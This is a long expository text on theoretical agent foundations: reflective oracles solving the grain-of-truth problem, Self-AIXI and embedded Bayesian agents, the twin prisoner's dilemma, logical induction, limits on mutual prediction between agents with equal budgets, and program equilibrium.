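The class of all strategies computable by machines with a fixed reflective oracle solves the problem. It contains every computable strategy, including tit-for-tat and all the other strategies above.

To respond optimally, a player has to compare the values of its available actions. An action's value is the discounted payoff the player expects if it takes that action and plays optimally afterwards. A machine with the oracle can estimate these values as precisely as it likes, because discounting gives distant rounds little weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rounds after the next 50 carry about half a per cent of the total weight. But the machine can't use estimates to confirm that two actions are exactly tied, which is also a problem for AIXI.

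Leike and colleagues solve it with a single question to the oracle. Suppose the actions are heads and tails, with values V(heads) and V(tails) on a scale from 0 to 1. The player describes a machine that outputs heads with probability

½ · (1 + V(heads) − V(tails)),

and asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. On a yes the player chooses heads, and on a no tails. If the values are 0.62 and 0.58, the probability is 0.52, so the answer is certainly yes. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly one half and the answer may be random, but then both actions are optimal. With more than two actions, the player compares them in pairs and keeps the better one each time.

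A machine with the oracle can carry out this procedure, so the resulting strategy is in the class. This holds for any beliefs that such a machine can compute, including beliefs based on the strategy ζ, the class's dominant member, which learns to predict every member. If each player uses ζ to model each opponent, every player's best response is in the class. Since ζ dominates all members, each player's beliefs then have a grain of truth about the other players.

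If the players know one another's programs from the start, they can reach equilibrium without learning. Each program obtains the source code of all the players, including its own, through Kleene's recursion theorem. It then works out the values of its actions against the others and uses the oracle to choose one. Every strategy is a best response to the rest, so they form a Nash equilibrium. They are also optimal after histories that never occur, a stronger property called *subgame perfection*.

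Suppose we change matching pennies so that the first player wins only half a dollar for matching on tails. The first player's two actions then have equal expected payoffs when the second plays heads with probability 1/3, and the second player's do when the first plays heads with probability 1/2. Any other pair of probabilities leads to a contradiction, so the oracle must answer yes to the first player's question half the time and to the second player's question a third of the time. Both players are indifferent and follow the oracle's answers without calculating these probabilities themselves.

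### Why the impossibility theorems don't apply

The class meets all of Nachbar's conditions except purity. Players learn because ζ is dominant, and the class is closed under every computable change to a strategy and contains the best responses. Wyeth and colleagues show that purity fails by constructing a strategy that has no deterministic counterpart. They number all the machines. In round t, the strategy asks the oracle whether machine t is more likely than not to play heads after the current history, then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If machine t is deterministic, the strategy never makes the same move as machine t in round t. Every deterministic strategy in the class is one of these machines, so each makes at least one move that this strategy would never make.

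The failure of purity also explains how rational players can randomise. Whatever a player believes, some best response is deterministic, because the player can always pick, say, heads when indifferent. But picking heads in every exact tie requires recognising exact ties, which machines with the oracle generally can't do. The class therefore typically excludes the deterministic best responses, but it contains the best response that lets the oracle break ties.

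Foster and Young's theorem is about almost all real-valued payoffs, whereas the players here have computable payoffs. Only countably many numbers are computable, so a random draw from a continuous distribution produces one with probability zero. The two results are therefore consistent. Wyeth and colleagues add that exact ties aren't a coincidence in their setting, because the mixture ζ includes machines whose behaviour depends on the oracle's answers. The oracle can therefore influence the forecasts enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

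The first reply is enough to avoid a contradiction, but it also shows the solution's limit. One could try to cover arbitrary payoffs by drawing them first and then choosing a reflective oracle that encodes them. That would make the players' forecasts depend on one another's private payoffs, a dependence that Foster and Young explicitly exclude. The oracle lets players with computable payoffs learn to predict each other, but it doesn't refute the claim that players with randomly drawn, private payoffs generally can't.

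### What the 2016 and 2025 papers proved

The solution came in stages. In 2015, Fallenstein and colleagues used reflective oracles for games with a single round. In 2016, Leike and colleagues proved that best responses are computable with such an oracle, and that players who know one another's strategies can play a Nash equilibrium. They also stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem immediately implies convergence for Bayesian players who know the game but not the other players' strategies. However, the theorem requires a class of strategies and a mixture of those strategies, and their paper constructed only a class of environments and a mixture over it.

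Wyeth and colleagues supplied both in August 2025 and gave the first proof that such players converge. They also corrected the earlier paper's statement that all players must know the others are Bayesian. The theorem needs only that the players' beliefs have a grain of truth. In matching pennies with very short-sighted players, the result implies that both eventually play heads about half the time, in a way neither can exploit.

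| What the players know | How they choose | What happens | First proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game and the other strategies | Best response | A subgame perfect Nash equilibrium | 2016 |
| The game only | Best response to ζ | Play comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium | 2025 |
| Neither | Thompson sampling | Each player is increasingly likely to be within ε of a best response | 2016 |

If the oracle is limit-computable, so are all of these strategies.

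### Thompson sampling in unknown games

A grain of truth isn't enough when players have to learn the rules as well. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two Bayesian players play matching pennies without knowing the game or that another player exists. The first, who wins when the coins match, plays heads, heads, tails over and over. The second always plays heads. The first player therefore wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins the rest, although either could win every round by adapting to the other.

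They don't adapt because each has a *dogmatic prior*, which gives a high probability to the hypothesis that any departure from the player's current habit leads to a payoff of 0 forever. Suppose the second player gives this hypothesis a probability of 90 per cent. Playing tails then has an expected value of at most 0.1, less than the one third the player already gets. The hypothesis correctly predicts everything that happens while the player sticks to heads, so the evidence never counts against it. The prior also gives positive weight to the truth, but the player never discovers it because that would require playing tails.

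A player who knew the game could rule out this fear. In matching pennies, a player can win half the rounds by flipping a coin, whatever the opponent does, so no belief about the opponent can justify settling for a third of them. A player who doesn't know the game can fear consequences that no opponent could cause.

*Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933, makes players test such beliefs. The player draws one hypothesis about the environment at random, with probability equal to its current weight, and acts as if it were true for enough rounds to cover most of the discounted future. Then the player draws again. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, 44 rounds cover 99 per cent of the discounted future. In about one draw in ten, the second player above would draw the hypothesis that tails is harmless, try tails, and learn that the hypothesis is right.

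Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proved in 2016 that a player who uses Thompson sampling is *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that the difference between the player's expected future payoff and the best possible one approaches zero on average. From one player's point of view, the other players are part of the environment. If the players share a reflective oracle, an environment that contains other Thompson samplers is in the class that each player's prior covers. So for any ε > 0, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. This holds in every computable game, including games that aren't repetitions of a single round.

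The guarantee is weaker in games where mistakes are permanent, because asymptotic optimality compares a player only with the best that is still possible after the moves already made. A player who tries an action that leads to a payoff of 0 forever counts as optimal from then on, since no later action can do better. The players also don't learn how others would react to moves that nobody makes, so they don't generally reach a subgame perfect equilibrium. Leike and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since players can't learn about parts of a game they never see.

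Wyeth and colleagues found that the hypotheses' weights must also add up to exactly 1, and that a machine with the oracle must be able to estimate them, because otherwise the random draw may fail to produce a hypothesis. The usual weights that favour short programs don't meet this condition, although they work for players who play a best response to ζ.

### Why would all the players share one oracle?

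All of these results assume that every player uses the same reflective oracle, but different oracles can select different equilibria. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and pass safely only if both keep left or both keep right. If one driver's oracle selects left and the other's selects right, they collide, even though each may be certain of what the other will do.

Repeated play may not fix this, because a strategy that uses one oracle need not belong to the class of strategies computable with another. A player's prior may therefore give no weight to the opponent's strategy, and in that case Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't apply.

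Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and concede that it is hard to justify, but they offer several partial replies. An agent that predicts its own behaviour can sensibly use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and about its surroundings. The convergence results should also hold when the rest of the world doesn't use an oracle, as long as the world's behaviour is in the class, which includes everything computable. More speculatively, members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might share something like an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues also note that people have limited computing power, so their reasoning about one another's reasoning must stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops.

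The reply about a world without an oracle is the strongest, but it applies only to a player who faces computable opponents, and the grain of truth problem is about opponents as powerful as the player. The appeal to a common culture works better for coordination on the road than for matching pennies, where the players have opposed interests and no reason to agree on a source of predictions.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, assessed the approach after the 2016 paper and regards it as significant progress, because it shows that the grain of truth problem isn't inherently unsolvable and provides a framework for studying agents that can reason about their equals. But Kosoy doubts that it will lead to the eventual solution. A reflective oracle in effect selects an equilibrium for every possible game in advance, while a realistic theory would have to explain how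 players arrive at one, perhaps through some kind of negotiation. Real agents would also need a computable substitute for the oracle, and there would probably be many, so the problem of getting agents to share one would remain.

Kosoy thinks players would not need to share a reflective oracle if there is a natural family of them such that whatever a machine can compute with one, it can compute, at least approximately, with any other. Each player could then use any oracle from the family. Opponents of equal power are just one example of an environment too complex for an agent to simulate, and Kosoy's other main doubt is whether reflective oracles help with any of the others. Kosoy considers the uncomputability of reflective oracles the least serious objection, since limited versions probably exist. As an alternative, Kosoy proposes letting an agent's beliefs rule out some kinds of behaviour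 without assigning exact probabilities to the rest.

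## Agents that predict their own actions

Each player in the last section worked out its own best plan and was uncertain only about the game and the other players. An agent can also predict its own future actions. Wyeth and colleagues compare this with human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

An agent that predicts its own actions faces the problem of closure even if it has no opponents. Its actions depend on its predictions, so changing its prior also changes the behaviour that the prior has to cover. For the predictions to be reliable, the agent's class must contain the agent that results from using that class.

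### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans each action by considering every sequence of actions it might take and every way the environment might respond. Even with two possible actions at each step, there are more than a million sequences of 20 actions. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya, Hutter and colleagues, 2023) introduced *Self-AIXI*, which replaces this search with a prediction of its own future actions. Self-AIXI uses two Bayesian mixtures: ξ, which covers possible environments, as in AIXI, and ζ, which covers policies the agent itself might be following. It updates ζ on its own past actions.

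For each available action, Self-AIXI estimates the total discounted reward from taking that action now and then behaving as ζ predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate. This optimises only one action at a time, but the improvements accumulate. Once ζ has learned to predict these one-step improvements, improving on its predictions amounts to planning two steps ahead. ζ then learns to predict the two-step planning as well, and so on.

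Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under certain assumptions, two of which turned out to be problematic. The first is that the class of policies includes Self-AIXI's own. Wyeth and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the proof relies on this assumption without constructing a class that satisfies it. They showed that the policies computable with a fixed reflective oracle form such a class. Self-AIXI can use the oracle to choose its actions, as the players in the last section do, so its own policy is in the class. The environments can either use the same oracle or belong to a class whose mixture has estimable forecasts.

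The second assumption is that the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward that ζ predicts is not much larger after actions the agent avoids than after actions it takes. Wyeth and colleagues did not prove this assumption, and it can fail.

Suppose a task has two rounds. Resting gives a reward of 0.1 in either round. Pressing a button gives no reward in the first round, but gives a reward of 1 in the second if the agent also pressed it in the first. Suppose ζ assigns only a 5 per cent probability to the agent pressing again after pressing once. Pressing in the first round has an expected value of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145, while resting twice gives 0.2, so the agent rests. If it pressed once, it would certainly press again, because the second press gives a reward of 1 immediately. But it never presses the first time, so ζ's 5 per cent estimate is never corrected. AIXI would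 consider both rounds together and press twice.

Meulemans and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI can fail to converge to the best policy even when its class contains that policy. Their proof uses a computable environment and a simplicity prior based on a specially chosen universal machine. Looking a fixed number of steps ahead doesn't help, which refutes a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that only exotic classes would violate the second assumption. An agent that looks further ahead over time does converge to a best response to its beliefs, but this brings back the planning that self-prediction was meant to replace.

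Random exploration is another remedy. An agent that sometimes presses the button by accident will press it again, and ζ will learn to expect this. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove without the second assumption that Self-AIXI with random exploration eventually comes within any chosen margin of optimal behaviour. The margin never disappears, because the agent never stops exploring.

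Kim and Lee also present an agent, AIQI, that has no model of its environment. It predicts the total reward that will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but sometimes acts at random. The rewards depend on AIQI's later actions, which depend on its later predictions, so its class of predictors must contain the true distribution of its own rewards. A reflective oracle again provides such a class, as long as AIQI can break ties at random.

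### Hypotheses that include the agent

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself, ζ, separate from its beliefs about the world, ξ. Its actions update only ζ, and its observations update only ξ. Meulemans and colleagues merge the two. Each hypothesis is a *universe*, a probability distribution over the whole sequence of the agent's actions and observations, including its rewards. An *embedded Bayesian agent* has a prior over universes and predicts with their mixture, ρ. It updates the weight of every universe after each action and each observation, so its actions can change its beliefs about the rest of the world.

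The agent conditions ρ on each action it could take and chooses the action with the best predicted outcome. This requires ρ to give every action a positive probability after every history, since conditioning on an event of probability zero means dividing zero by zero. Including one universe that generates everything at random is enough to meet this requirement.

If ρ dominates the true universe, the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins applies to the whole sequence, so the agent's forecasts of its own actions and of everything else it observes converge to the true probabilities. But the true universe includes the agent itself, with its prior and its method of choosing actions, and any other agents. Levin's class of semimeasures is too small to include such a universe, because an agent that uses the class to predict its actions and observations together, called joint AIXI, behaves in a way that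 falls outside the class.

### A mixture that its own machines can query

Embedded agents use ρ, so a class of universes that contains them must contain machines that can use ρ. But ρ is itself a mixture of what those machines produce. Meulemans and colleagues solve this circular problem with a *reflective universal inductor*, a mixture over machines that can query that same mixture through an oracle. Each query tests whether ρ's probability for a given next bit, after a given history, is above a fraction p. The bits encode actions and observations. The oracle answers by the same rules as a reflective oracle.

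Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a mixture exists for every lower semicomputable prior that gives each machine positive weight, including a prior that favours short programs. Whether each prior has only one such mixture is an open question.

Reflective oracles also provide a mixture that belongs to its own class, so the two constructions are alternatives. They differ in several ways:

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
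|---|---|---|
| Subject of a query | The output of any machine | The forecast of one mixture |
| Machines that never answer | The oracle divides the missing probability between the outputs | The missing probability stays missing |
| Agents' priors | May differ | Must be the same |
| Queries before each output bit | Any number | At most a number fixed in advance |
| Planning | Over an infinite future | Over a finite future, which can grow |

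Suppose machines that never output anything have a total weight of 0.2, and all the others always output a bit. The reflective universal inductor's probabilities for the first bit then add up to 0.8, as they would in Solomonoff's mixture. With a reflective oracle, the probabilities add up to 1. Meulemans and colleagues interpret the missing 0.2 as the probability that the universe stops, and the agent with it.

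The existence proof depends on limiting queries, so before each bit a machine must compute, without the oracle, how many queries it may need. Under this limit, an agent can't compute exact values over an infinite future. But it can, for example, plan t steps ahead in round t with an error of at most 1/t, and its choices then approach the best response to its beliefs.

These agents are machines that query ρ, so a universe containing several of them in a computable environment is in the class, and ρ dominates it. Each agent's predictions of its own behaviour and of what it observes of the others therefore converge to the truth. No agent has to simulate another, because the inductor's answers are already consistent with the other agents' use of it. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that this consistency is in a sense precomputed. All the agents must share one oracle, as in the last section,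 and here they must also share a prior.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

An agent that learns from its own actions may behave differently from the players of classical game theory. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Meulemans and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

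Let p be the probability that the twin cooperates if the agent does, and q the probability that the twin cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2p. Defecting has an expected payoff of 3q + (1 − q), which equals 1 + 2q. Cooperating is therefore better exactly when p − q is greater than 1/2. If the agent knows that the twin will make the same choice, p is 1 and q is 0, so the agent expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

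The agents don't have to know from the start that they are copies. In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, two identical agents play the game repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each assigns some prior probability to the other being a copy, and the rest to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior. A copy makes the same move as the agent, while an independent player's move doesn't depend on the agent's. So p − q is the probability that the other is a copy, and the agent cooperates once this rises above one half.

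Suppose this probability starts at 0.1. Both agents defect in the first round, and since they are identical, their moves always match. Each match is evidence that they are copies. The table assumes that in each of the first four rounds, half of the prior's remaining policies would defect.

| Rounds of mutual defection | Share of policies that would have defected throughout | Probability that the other is a copy | Next move |
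|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | Defect |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.18 | Defect |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.31 | Defect |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.47 | Defect |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.64 | Cooperate |

From the fifth round on, both agents cooperate. But if policies that always defect make up more than a ninth of the prior, the probability never reaches one half and both agents defect forever. Their forecasts become accurate in either case, so the theory doesn't by itself predict cooperation.

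### Why similar agents make simple universes

An agent can treat its own choice as evidence about another agent's only if its prior connects the two. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior makes this connection automatically. Suppose an agent's program is 1,000 bits long. Describing a universe that runs the program twice takes the program plus a short instruction, say 20 bits, for a total of 1,020 bits. Describing a universe that runs it alongside an unrelated 1,000-bit program takes about 2,000 bits. The first universe therefore has about 2⁹⁸⁰ times the prior weight of the second.

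Meulemans and colleagues measure the connection as the ratio of a universe's prior weight to the product of the separate weights of its two parts, the agent's policy and the environment. The ratio is 1 if the parts are independent. In the twin example, if a policy has a weight of 1/1000 and the copy hypothesis has a weight of 0.1, the ratio is about 100 for the universe in which both players use that policy. They prove that under a simplicity prior the ratio has no upper limit, whichever universal machine defines the prior.

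They conclude that simplicity favours a high prior probability of facing a copy, and hence cooperation, but the theorem shows only that some policies and environments are strongly connected. A universe with a copy is far more likely than any particular universe with an unrelated program, but there are many unrelated programs. If the instruction to run a second copy takes 20 bits, the copy hypothesis may start with a probability of only about one in a million. "Always defect" is also a short program, and the twins never cooperate if such policies have much more prior weight than the copy hypothesis. Which has more weight may depend on the universal machine.

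### The causal objection

*Causal decision theory* recommends the action with the best effects, which against a twin is defecting. The twin's choice is already settled or happens elsewhere, so the agent's choice can't influence it. The probability x that the twin cooperates is therefore the same whatever the agent does. Cooperating is worth 2x and defecting is worth 1 + 2x, which is always 1 more. On this view, an agent that cooperates because cooperation would be good news about its twin confuses evidence with influence. The philosopher David Lewis defended defection in this case in 1979.

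Embedded Bayesian agents instead follow a version of *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that the agent would be happiest to learn it had taken. Meulemans and colleagues argue that causal reasoning is correct for an agent that stands outside the system it models and intervenes in it. But an embedded agent's deliberation is an event in the universe it models. If the agent treats its choice as an outside intervention, it ignores evidence about similar agents and gets a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

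The disagreement is about what to hold fixed when an agent asks what would happen if it defected. The causal calculation holds the twin's move fixed, so it includes the outcome in which one twin defects and the other cooperates. Two identical deterministic programs in identical situations can never produce that outcome. A causal theorist can accept this and still maintain that, whatever the twin is doing, defecting gives the agent a better result. The argument from embeddedness doesn't refute that position, but it makes a stronger case about design. Anyone choosing one program to run in both places would choose one that cooperates, and a causal theorist can agree with that too.

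The evidential approach has its own difficulty when the agents are sure what they will do. If both are certain to cooperate, the probability that the twin cooperates given that the agent defects is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define it as a limit of less certain beliefs. Suppose the agent starts with a 99 per cent chance that both cooperate and a 1 per cent chance that both defect, and the second number shrinks to zero. Throughout, if the agent defects, the twin does too, so cooperating is best. But if the 1 per cent is instead the chance that the agent defects alone, the agent expects a payoff of 3 from defecting, so defecting is best. The best action therefore depends on which sequence of beliefs is used, even though both end in the same certainty.

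Evidence from one's own actions can also mislead. Like the players in the last section, an embedded agent has a dogmatic prior if it takes any departure from its usual policy as a sign that its universe has low rewards. Meulemans and colleagues show that when agents also have to learn the rules of their environment, any deterministic policy can look optimal under a suitable dogmatic prior.

In that setting, an agent that keeps its beliefs about itself and the world separate can also learn to cooperate with its twin if it gives enough prior weight to an environment that copies its moves. This belief is false, because the agent's move does not cause the twin's, but it leads to the same behaviour. The agents' behaviour therefore depends at least as much on their priors as on their decision theory.

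### Logical induction

All the agents so far rely on devices that no algorithm can compute. But the output of an agent's own program is a mathematical fact, and an ordinary algorithm can hold sensible beliefs about mathematical facts it is uncertain of. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues describe such an algorithm in *Logical Induction* (2016). It assigns a probability to every sentence of a mathematical language, such as arithmetic, and revises these probabilities from day to day as a theorem prover produces new proofs.

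The algorithm treats these probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The *traders* are programs that run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. Each day, a trader specifies how many shares it would buy or sell at every possible price, and these amounts must vary continuously with the prices.

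The algorithm gives the traders limited budgets and looks for prices at which their combined orders can't make a profit. Suppose one trader buys 0.8 − p shares of a sentence at price p, where a negative number means selling, and a wealthier one buys 2(0.5 − p). Their combined order is 1.8 − 3p, which is zero at a price of 0.6. This price is a fixed point because there is no excess demand or supply to move it. With many sentences and traders, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such prices exist, and the algorithm searches for fractions that come close enough.

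A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without bound. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. This condition has many consequences. For example, if no efficient program can find a pattern in the digits of π that are too far out to compute in time, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for those digits.

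The prices are the output of an algorithm, so some sentences in the market are about the prices themselves. Suppose the price of a sentence S is 0.7 today, and the sentence "today's price of S is above 0.6" costs only 0.5. A trader can buy the second sentence and gain 50 cents a share once the theorem prover checks the price. If such errors kept happening, the trader would exploit the market, so the errors must eventually disappear, and the inductor comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs. The guarantee doesn't cover prices very close to 0.6, because a trader whose orders vary continuously can't switch abruptly from buying to selling there.

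Similar results hold for the inductor's future beliefs. Today's price of S approaches the price that the inductor expects S to have on a given later day, since otherwise traders could profit from the expected change. The inductor also learns to trust its later prices. On the assumption that the price of S on the later day will be above 0.8, it gives S a probability of at least about 0.8 today.

The counterpart of the liar machine is a sentence stating that its own price today is below one half. If the price were well below one half, the sentence would be true and buyers would profit. If it were well above, the sentence would be false and sellers would profit. The price therefore approaches one half. Unlike a reflective oracle's answer, this price is deterministic, so a slower program can compute it exactly and then do whatever the inductor assigned lower probability, as in Putnam's construction.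 Logical induction is consistent with the diagonal argument because it guarantees only that efficient traders can't profit from its mistakes. The algorithm itself needs far more time than those traders do.

These guarantees apply only in the limit, and there is no useful bound on when they take effect. A trader that can exploit an error may start with a tiny budget and take a very long time to move the price. Each sentence's price converges, but no algorithm can compute, for every sentence and every margin, a day by which the price has settled to within that margin. Such an algorithm would make it possible to estimate the limiting prices to any precision. Another algorithm could then use those estimates to label every sentence of arithmetic true or false without contradicting the axioms or itself, which Rosser's version of Gödel's theorem rules out. A Bayesian mixture has a stronger guarantee,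 because its prior weights limit its total loss from the first symbol on.

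## Predicting a peer with limited time and memory

A logical inductor needs far more time than its traders, and any general simulator also needs more time than the machines it simulates. This limits what a predictor with a fixed budget can learn about a peer with the same budget.

### The cost of running another machine

A universal machine takes more steps than the machine it runs, mostly because it has a fixed number of tapes, while the machine it runs may have any number. It must therefore keep several simulated tapes on one of its own. In the simple method, it marks each simulated head's position and moves its own head back and forth between the marks. After t steps the marks can be about t cells apart, so simulating t steps can take about t² steps.

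In 1966, Hennie and Stearns found a method that takes only about t log t steps to simulate t steps. Their universal machine keeps the symbols under all the simulated heads side by side and moves the contents of the tapes instead of the heads. It divides each simulated tape into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on cells and leaves some cells empty, so that most moves shift only the smallest blocks. A block of 2ᵏ cells needs to move only about once every 2ᵏ steps, and moving it takes time proportional to 2ᵏ. Each block size therefore adds about t steps, and there are about log₂ t sizes. Simulating a million steps takes about 20 million steps, times a constant that depends on the simulated machine.

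A class of functions defined by a time limit such as n² has no universal member. Take the yes/no functions that machines can compute in at most c·n² steps, where n is the length of the input and c may differ between machines. (Constant factors matter little, because a machine with a larger alphabet can pack several symbols into one cell and do several steps at once.) Suppose this class had a universal member U. A contrarian could then take a number i, run U on the pair (i, i) and give the opposite answer. Its step limit would be only about four times that of U, because the pair is about twice as long as i. The contrarian would therefore be in the class too, and U would be wrong about it. The same argument works for n³ or any similar limit.

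The *time hierarchy theorem* of 1965 makes the gap more precise. With the simulation of Hennie and Stearns, it states that for any reasonable time limit T(n), some yes/no question can be answered within that limit but not in a time that grows more slowly than T(n)/log T(n). For example, some questions take more than n² steps but at most n³. In the proof, the contrarian simulates machine i on input i until its own time runs out, and gives the opposite answer if machine i has finished by then. Unlike many claims that a problem is hard, the theorem doesn't depend on unproved conjectures, which a new algorithm can overturn.

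Simulation adds less overhead in memory than in time because a machine can reuse memory. A universal machine needs only a constant factor more memory than the machine it simulates. But that constant depends on the simulated machine and has no upper limit across machines, and the contrarian argument again rules out a universal member.

### Two programs with equal budgets

Suppose two deterministic programs play matching pennies. Each can run for a million steps and needs 20 steps to simulate one step of the other. Each program starts simulating the other from the beginning. The table shows how far the simulations get.

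| Program | Steps it completes |
|---|---|
| The first program | 1,000,000 |
| The second, as the first simulates it | 50,000 |
| The first, inside that simulation | 2,500 |
| The second, one level further in | 125 |
| The first, at the innermost level | 6 |

If two programs each try to simulate the other to the end before choosing a move, neither computes the other's move. A faster simulator wouldn't change this, because simulating an opponent to the end and then replying takes at least one more step than the opponent takes. If both programs succeeded, each would have taken more steps than the other, which is impossible.

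Each program therefore needs a rule for what to do when time runs out. If both rules are to play heads, the first program, which wins when the coins match, wins every time. The second program's programmer can easily foresee this and replace the simulation with the single instruction "play tails". But a shortcut that makes a prediction faster also makes the predictor easier to predict. The new program finishes at once, so the first program can now run it to the end and play tails too.

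The deadlock ends if one program is allowed enough steps. A program allowed somewhat more than 20 million steps can run a program allowed one million steps to the end, including whatever the second program does when its time runs out, and always make the winning reply.

### Scriven's avoider

Philosophers reached the same problem by asking whether human behaviour is predictable. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, described a person who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about any difference between the available choices. This avoider can respond to a prediction without being told it. For example, an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver in effect reveals a forecast that the driver will have an accident, and the driver may take more care as a result. An avoider who knows what data the predictor has can also work out the prediction independently.

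In his proof, Scriven supposes that the predictor's data imply that the avoider will choose a certain option. The avoider has the same data and enough time to draw the same conclusion, and so chooses something else. The data therefore imply either a false prediction or none. An avoider who works out the prediction and violates it always escapes, whereas one who flips a coin between two options escapes half the time.

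Scriven allows that a third person might predict both the predictor and the avoider, unless the avoider also wants to escape that person and knows that person's data. An avoider with n options can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions at once. Scriven also considers predictions about frequencies. If the predictor expects the avoider to pick from the first half of the options 70 per cent of the time, the avoider can do so 30 per cent of the time. Under this rule, a forecast of 50 per cent would be correct. Every continuous rule has such a fixed point, so the avoider needs a rule with a sudden jump to falsify every forecast.

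Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the argument assumes, without stating it, that the predictor has enough time to work out what the avoider will do and that the avoider has enough time to copy the predictor's calculation. If the predictor has too little time, its failure shows only that it was too slow. But the time each needs depends on how much the other has. If the avoider calculates for an hour, the predictor might need two hours to work out the result. An avoider with a little over two hours could copy that calculation, but the predictor would then need more than four.

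Lewis and Richardson call the assumption that the predictor and the avoider can both have enough time the *Compatibility Premise*. They think it is easy to accept by accident because "both can do enough calculation" has two meanings. It can mean that for any avoider there could be a predictor with enough time, and that for any predictor there could be an avoider with enough time. Both claims are plausible. It can also mean that a single predictor and a single avoider could both have enough time against each other, which is what Scriven needs.

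Giving the avoider unlimited time to finish the calculation before choosing does not rescue Scriven's argument, because the predictor could have unlimited time too. Lewis and Richardson point out that neither would then ever stop unless the Compatibility Premise were true. They accept any time limit for the avoider, however high, but they require that there be one.

Their reply seems right, and it is easy to prove for deterministic machines. If a reliable predictor and an avoider who copies it both finished, the final prediction would be both right and wrong. The avoider copies the final version, so it doesn't matter how often the predictor reconsiders or reverses the prediction before then. Scriven's argument then shows only that every predictor has some possible avoider it can't predict, which is the diagonal argument again.

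### Devices that try to infer each other

The physicist David Wolpert proved a similar result that doesn't involve time or computation. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) starts from a set of possible histories of the universe. An *inference device* is a pair of functions on these histories. One gives the device's set-up, which includes the question it is considering, and the other gives its conclusion, yes or no. The device *infers* a quantity, such as tomorrow's weather, if for every possible value there is a set-up that guarantees a correct answer to whether the quantity has that value. The answer must be correct in every history with that set-up.

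No device can infer everything, because no device can correctly answer the question "Is your answer to this question no?" Wolpert argues that this refutes Laplace's claim that a vast enough intellect could foresee the whole future. A team of devices with a supervisor that chooses among them can't infer everything either, because the team counts as one device.

Wolpert's second theorem is that two *distinguishable* devices can't both infer each other's conclusions. Devices are distinguishable if every set-up of one can occur together with every set-up of the other. For example, a device called Bob could be asked whether Alice's answer is yes, while Alice, the other device, is asked whether Bob's answer is no. Bob is right only if he gives the same answer as Alice, and Alice is right only if she gives the opposite answer to Bob, so they can't both be right.

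Whatever the two devices answer, exactly one of them is wrong, just as exactly one player wins a round of matching pennies, so their error probabilities for this pair of questions add up to 1. The theorem holds even in a finite universe, for devices more powerful than any Turing machine, and when the devices answer after the event. But it only rules out both devices being guaranteed to answer every question correctly. If each device only has to say whether the other's answer is yes, both can be right.

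It follows that in any set of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the others. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) also defines a *strong inference device*, the counterpart of a universal Turing machine, and proves that no universe contains more than one. A strong inference device must be able to control another device's set-up as well as infer its conclusion, and two devices can't do that to each other. By contrast, any number of universal Turing machines can exist, since they are easy to copy.

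### Cooperation by simulation

These results rule out reliable mutual prediction when one side wants to be unpredictable. But in the prisoner's dilemma, both players may gain from being predictable. In a *program game*, each player submits a program that reads the other's program and chooses a move. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

The simplest program that achieves cooperation does not try to predict its opponent. It compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another program. The comparison is quick, but a single extra space in one copy makes both defect. In Filan's (2026) interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld recalls a tournament in which many programs looked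 for particular words in the opponent's code. As he remembers it, the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) introduced the program already mentioned, which cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. It responds to what the opponent does, however the opponent's code is written. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations contains 1/ε runs on average, including the original. The table uses the earlier payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, if only one player defects, 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator.

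| ε | Average number of runs | Chance of more than 100 runs | Payoff to an opponent who always defects | Program's payoff against that opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Almost zero | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.6% | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 37% | 1.03 | 0.99 |

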